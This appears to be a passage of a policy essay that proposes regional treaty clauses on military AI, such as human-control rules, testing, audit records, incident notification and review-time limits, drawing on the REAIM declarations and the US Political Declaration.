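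The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 24 of NATO's 32 members as endorsers but only two from ASEAN, the Philippines and Singapore. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, whose defence ministers jointly recommended leaving the landmine ban, are not on the list. They may simply not have signed yet, and Finland, which also left the ban, did sign.

Voluntary texts can still spread when governments copy them. In the Seoul text (REAIM, 2024), governments agreed that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and called for "measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force". ASEAN's defence ministers used the same words in Penang five months later.

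The United States led a parallel effort, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Steene and Jenks (2023) print its ten measures with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to write the measures. They cover all military AI, including payroll software, and the endorsing states promise to publish information on how they carry them out. Membership grew quickly at first. Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that 45 countries had joined by mid-November 2023, and Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) gives 54 the following March, when the endorsers planned three working groups. The declaration's present status is doubtful because it relied on the United States to convene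 the other states, and it is unclear whether the Trump administration, which did not endorse the A Coruña text, has continued to do so.

The 18-member Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) went further than either process. Its members include Kenneth Payne, who ran the simulated nuclear crises, and Michael Horowitz, who studied automation bias. According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), governments in A Coruña took up two of the commission's five core recommendations. They left out a binding agreement on nuclear decisions, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts.

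### Clauses that most ministries could accept

The easiest clause would require each ministry to name one officer for each AI system that helps to find, select or attack targets, and to give that officer the power to suspend it. Governments encouraged clear chains of command and a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer, in the A Coruña text (REAIM, 2026). One official per department cannot know every system, so the Global Commission's call for a written record of who is responsible for what, from design onward, is better.

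Hardly any government would object in principle to a clause making a named officer answerable for each AI system, but some officers would. Software that changes with every update is hard to answer for, and an officer who cannot suspend a system is only there to take the blame. Under the clause, each ministry would keep a register of its systems, listing the version in service, its approved uses and the responsible officer. The register could also record any change in who can command a system, which would help guard against coups.

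Training against automation bias has the widest support. It appears in the Political Declaration and the Commission's report, and the A Coruña text adds a "structured training and familiarisation phase" before an officer uses a system in operations. In their commentary on the Political Declaration, Steene and Jenks expect that officers who understand a system's capabilities and limits will trust it less blindly. The evidence only partly supports this, because Horowitz and Kahn found the strongest bias in people with a little knowledge of AI. A one-day course could therefore leave officers worse at refusing bad advice than before.

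The clause should require a test as well as a course. Every year, officers would review cases with planted errors, and those who missed too many would stop approving targets until they had retrained. GC REAIM also warns of anchoring, where an early estimate from a machine, such as projected casualties, skews a person's later judgement even after new data contradicts it. A simple drill against this is to have officers write down their own estimate before they see the software's. Commanders who are short of staff would object to losing reviewers to retraining.

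A hotline would be an even smaller commitment. ASEAN's defence establishments already have a direct communications link, and the A Coruña text suggests that governments consider "crisis-communication arrangements". Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary actions that make a state's intentions clearer to others. The A Coruña list also includes tabletop exercises and, where national security allows, sharing national policies and visiting each other's facilities. Few would object to these measures, but making them useful would be difficult.

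The clause would oblige the ministry to connect the hotline to the register and to the units that fly the drones. If a navy finds a neighbour's drone inside its waters and calls to ask whether anybody is controlling it, the duty officer needs to know within minutes whether the drone still has contact with its operator and what it will do if it has lost contact. A hotline that reaches a general without this information would probably make the crisis worse, because the caller may think "we don't know" is a lie.

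States in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa could easily sign a clause that no AI system may decide to use nuclear weapons, because their nuclear-weapon-free zones already ban the weapons. The clause would not change what their defence ministries do, so its value would lie in asking the nuclear powers to make the same promise to the region.

Those powers have already promised something similar, though not in a binding form. In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. GC REAIM cites this, together with a 2022 paper by France, Britain and the United States, as evidence that all five recognised nuclear powers have made such a commitment. Yet according to RSIS, all the nuclear-armed states voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. They seem willing to describe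 their own practice but not to let others set terms for it. The Commission allows for this by accepting "national policy declarations" as a way to reach what it calls a legally binding commitment, although a government can usually withdraw such a declaration when it likes.

The scope of the promise matters as much as its legal force. Biden and Xi spoke of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Seoul text covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions, which would include software that interprets a radar warning or drafts a president's options. IGEP, a group of eminent persons on nuclear disarmament, also wants effective human oversight in "all decisions related to nuclear weapons". In a nuclear-armed state, the wider wording would require staff to find every program that feeds into a decision on nuclear use and decide who checks its output. NATO, which has three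 nuclear powers among its members, is the only one of the four bodies where the clause would have much practical effect, but it is also where the clause would meet the most resistance.

### Clauses on research and testing

Most of the harder clauses depend on records. The Commission wants an audit trail covering a system's whole life, including its training and test data, its settings, every software patch, its outputs and the points at which a person intervened. Governments accepted a shorter version in A Coruña. A clause on records would oblige a ministry to require them in its contracts, because a supplier that has not kept them during design cannot recreate them afterwards.

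Suppliers and armies would object on grounds of secrecy, as they do to inspections. The Political Declaration meets the armies' objection by requiring records that a state's own defence staff can audit, and the commentary says outsiders have no claim to see them. A regional clause could keep that rule and add a yearly signed statement from each ministry that its own auditors have checked the records. This would fall far short of verification, but it would identify who had signed a false statement.

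Test requirements have good precedents too. The Political Declaration says that each system should have well-defined uses and pass rigorous tests for those uses, and that states should monitor self-learning systems for any loss of safety features. Under the A Coruña text, governments should include testing in their purchasing rules and limit each system to the uses for which they have tested it. A new use would then require new tests, as it does under NATO's principles.

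In 2025 Japan's defence ministry published guidelines on responsible AI in the research and development of defence equipment. Officials sort projects by risk, and the riskier ones go through a legal and policy review as well as a technical one. The ministry will not develop weapons that fail the legal review, including fully autonomous lethal weapons. The guidelines cover research and development, so they don't settle how units use the equipment years later, but they involve lawyers while engineers can still change the design. A regional body could adopt the same process without asking members to reveal their weapons. Ministries that want equipment quickly and small companies that cannot afford the tests would object.

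Joint test sites would help with the cost. None of the cross-regional texts proposes them, and the closest is the A Coruña suggestion of visits to facilities, although NATO plans a shared testing network. The case for sharing is partly statistical. If a system passes n independent trials without a single failure, testers can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below:

3 / n

A ministry that can afford 30 trials of a drone's stop function, and sees no failures, can rule out only a failure rate above 10%. If all eleven ASEAN members ran 30 trials each on the same drone and pooled the results, they would have 330 trials and, again with no failures, could rule out a rate above about 1%. They would have to test the same version under comparable conditions, so pooling suits equipment that several members buy from one foreign supplier. A supplier might also take a request for test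 data more seriously from eleven customers than from one.

Ministries would hesitate to let a neighbour watch their drones fail in tests, and the country hosting the tests would learn the most. Starting with commercial drones for sea patrols, which nobody treats as very secret, would avoid some of these problems.

The remaining research clause would limit joint funding. The precedent is the European Defence Fund's ban on certain autonomous weapons. Other regions could adopt a ban more easily in one respect, because they have little joint money and so nobody would lose a grant. Brunei's proposal in Pattaya for a research consortium would have been the natural place for the clause. It would require the office that runs a joint project to refuse any weapon that its operator cannot stop, and to define "stop" in writing. Governments that have arms industries or plan to build such weapons later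 would object. The clause would not affect what members develop with their own budgets.

### Clauses that armies will resist

If a regional agreement included shared weapons reviews, members would use one list of questions to check whether a new system is legal. They would also apply the list to software that recommends targets, and repeat the review after any update that changes how a system behaves. In A Coruña, governments endorsed legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons and suggested that states share their methods. Singapore and Türkiye signed, although neither is a party to the protocol that contains the duty to review. Other non-parties could also endorse reviews without joining the protocol.

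Some ministries would argue that reviewing targeting software concedes that it is a weapon. The clause could avoid that dispute by listing the software by what it does. Many ministries also have few or no lawyers who can review an AI system. The clause would require them to hire such lawyers or borrow them from a neighbouring state, and the Commission's proposed expert network could have supplied some.

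Incident notification would be much harder to agree on. Both the Commission and the A Coruña text support incident reporting within armed forces, but no state has promised to notify its neighbours. A better precedent is the 1986 treaty, concluded after the Chernobyl disaster, that obliges governments to warn others of a nuclear accident whose radiation could cross a border. A military AI clause could be similarly narrow, covering three events: a system crosses a border without an order, keeps operating after a command to stop, or attacks a target that nobody approved. Members would have, say, 72 hours to report.

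Intelligence services would object that an enemy would learn from a report which systems fail. Government lawyers would worry about claims for damages. A state at war would report almost nothing, and could argue that this was justified. In peacetime, though, the clause would change a ministry's habits, because a unit that now deletes an embarrassing log would have to send it to the named officer, who would have a deadline.

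No cross-regional text sets a minimum time for reviewing a target or a limit on how many targets one person may approve. The text from The Hague, REAIM (2023), came closest. Governments asked there for human oversight that takes account of people's "constraints in time and capacities", and in A Coruña they added fatigue. A regional agreement could turn these remarks into a rule by setting numerical limits.

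A regional agreement would need to set both a maximum number of cases per officer per shift and a minimum time for each case. With only a cap of 20 cases, an officer could approve all of them in under seven minutes by spending 20 seconds on each. With only a 12-minute minimum, a commander could keep an officer at the screen for 16 hours to review 80 cases. Armies at war would object to both limits, and so would the Pentagon, whose doctrine foresees systems that initiate action while people monitor them. Governments would also need evidence for the figures, which joint exercises could provide.

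### One human-control clause, drafted twice

A weak version can be assembled from phrases that governments have already accepted:

> Members will maintain appropriate human judgement and control over the use of force when they employ AI systems, taking into account the operational context.

A testable version is longer, and its numbers are only illustrations:

A regional agreement could bar forces from attacking a target that software has recommended until a named officer has seen the evidence and its age, spent at least 12 minutes on the case, and recorded a reason for the decision. No officer could decide more than 20 such cases in eight hours. These two rules would not apply to defence against incoming missiles, shells or drones. An autonomous weapon would have to stop within 10 seconds of its operator's command, and break off its attack if it lost contact for 30 seconds. Members would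 keep the records for ten years and open them to auditors from outside the chain of command.

In a hypothetical case, a colonel runs a targeting headquarters with three reviewing officers on an eight-hour shift. At six in the morning the software presents 180 targets. The colonel does not know that 10% of them are wrong.

Under the weak clause, one officer can approve the whole list in an hour by spending 20 seconds on each target. The colonel has complied with the clause, because a human judged every case and the operational context is a fast-moving war. Under the testable clause, the three officers can decide only 60 cases between them, so the colonel has to choose the 60 that matter most or find six more reviewers.

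The table reuses the catch rates assumed earlier for review times of 20 seconds and 12 minutes, which were also invented:

| | Weak clause, one reviewer | Testable clause, three reviewers | Testable clause, nine reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets reviewed | 180 | 60 | 180 |
| Wrong targets among them | 18 | 6 | 18 |
| Share of errors caught | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong targets approved | 16 | 2 | 7 |

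Much of the gain from using three reviewers comes from attacking fewer targets, which the colonel's superiors will dislike. With nine reviewers, the headquarters keeps its pace and approves fewer than half as many wrong targets. Nine is still few compared with the size of a targeting cell before the Maven system.

If the software finds a mobile rocket launcher that will probably drive off within five minutes, the testable clause requires the colonel to let it go, even though it may fire on the colonel's troops an hour later. Negotiators would argue most over this case. They could add an exception for urgent targets, but it would need a yearly limit and a log of each use, because otherwise commanders could treat any target as urgent.

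In the afternoon, enemy jamming cuts the link between an autonomous drone and its operator over a town. Under the weak clause, the colonel may have decided beforehand that the drone should carry on, but the testable clause requires it to break off. Armies want autonomy largely because jamming cuts the link to the operator, so paragraph 3 removes much of its value to them. A milder version might let the drone continue towards a fixed military target that a person chose before launch, but forbid it to pick a new one.

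A month later, a parliamentary auditor could check compliance with the testable clause from the logs, which would list 60 decisions, the shortest taking 12 minutes, with a reason for each. An officer could leave a case open for 12 minutes without reviewing it, so the auditor would also want that officer's score on the planted errors. Under the weak clause, the auditor could only ask the colonel whether the day's work was appropriate.

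### Objections to regional rules

Some governments and lawyers fear that regional rules would fragment global law. The weapons talks in Geneva, the REAIM summits, the Political Declaration and the General Assembly's resolutions already address military AI, and *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) notes that recent UN discussions have added another forum. China argued in 2023 for working through the UN, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. If regions defined human control differently, a coalition of their troops would have no common standard, and suppliers could design for the loosest definition.

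The overlap between the existing forums is less harmful than it looks, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both the summits and the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI. RSIS therefore regards the UN track as a way of taking the summits' ideas to more states. Regional rules have also come before global ones without damage. Latin America agreed its nuclear-free zone in 1967, a year before the global Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. A regional agreement could adopt the definitions in the UN draft and provide that any stricter global rule replaces its own. Conflicting definitions are a real risk, but a poor reason to wait for the talks in Geneva, where one government can block agreement.

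The more serious problem is the handicap of complying when an adversary does not. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described it in A Coruña as a "prisoner's dilemma". The same fear of being the only side to comply makes armies resist inspection. Many of the clauses above do not create this problem. An army that trains its reviewers, tests its drones and keeps records hits more of its intended targets and wastes fewer missiles on civilian vehicles. Minimum review times, caps and the loss-of-contact rule do create the dilemma, because they slow a force down on purpose.

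For those clauses, the answer depends on whom a member is likely to fight. Lithuania faces a stronger army that will not accept such a rule, and governments in that position tend to abandon limits, as Lithuania did when it left the landmine ban. In Southeast Asia, the most likely opponent is often another member or a domestic rebel group. Cambodia and Thailand, which fought each other in July 2025, would both be bound by the same rule. A regional agreement could let members suspend a numerical limit against an opponent that ignores it, if they announce this publicly. But a government would use such a provision in the first hours of a war, when the limit matters most. It may be more honest for frontline states to agree to a lower minimum that they will keep than to promise a higher one and abandon it.

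Campaigners worry instead that rules legitimise what they regulate. Critics of the Hague text noted that it did not address AI-guided drones, and the governments in Seoul stressed that responsible use does "not hamper" research and development. The A Coruña text begins by claiming that military AI can and should contribute to peace, and says that it helps to protect civilians. The Commission was more careful and found "little empirical evidence" that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm. A company could advertise its targeting software as compliant with such a text, and a minister could quote the text in parliament, without either having changed anything.

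That criticism applies well to the weak clause, which lets a ministry gain a reputation for restraint without changing what it does. A regional body that can agree on nothing better might do less harm by publishing nothing. The criticism is a poor fit for the testable clause, because a drone that cannot stop within 10 seconds would violate it. Armies are buying these systems whether or not their region has an agreement, so declining to write one does not withhold approval from anybody. The agreement could also state that nothing in it authorises a weapon or weakens a member's support for a global ban. Costa Rica or the Philippines could then sign it without giving up what they ask for in Geneva.
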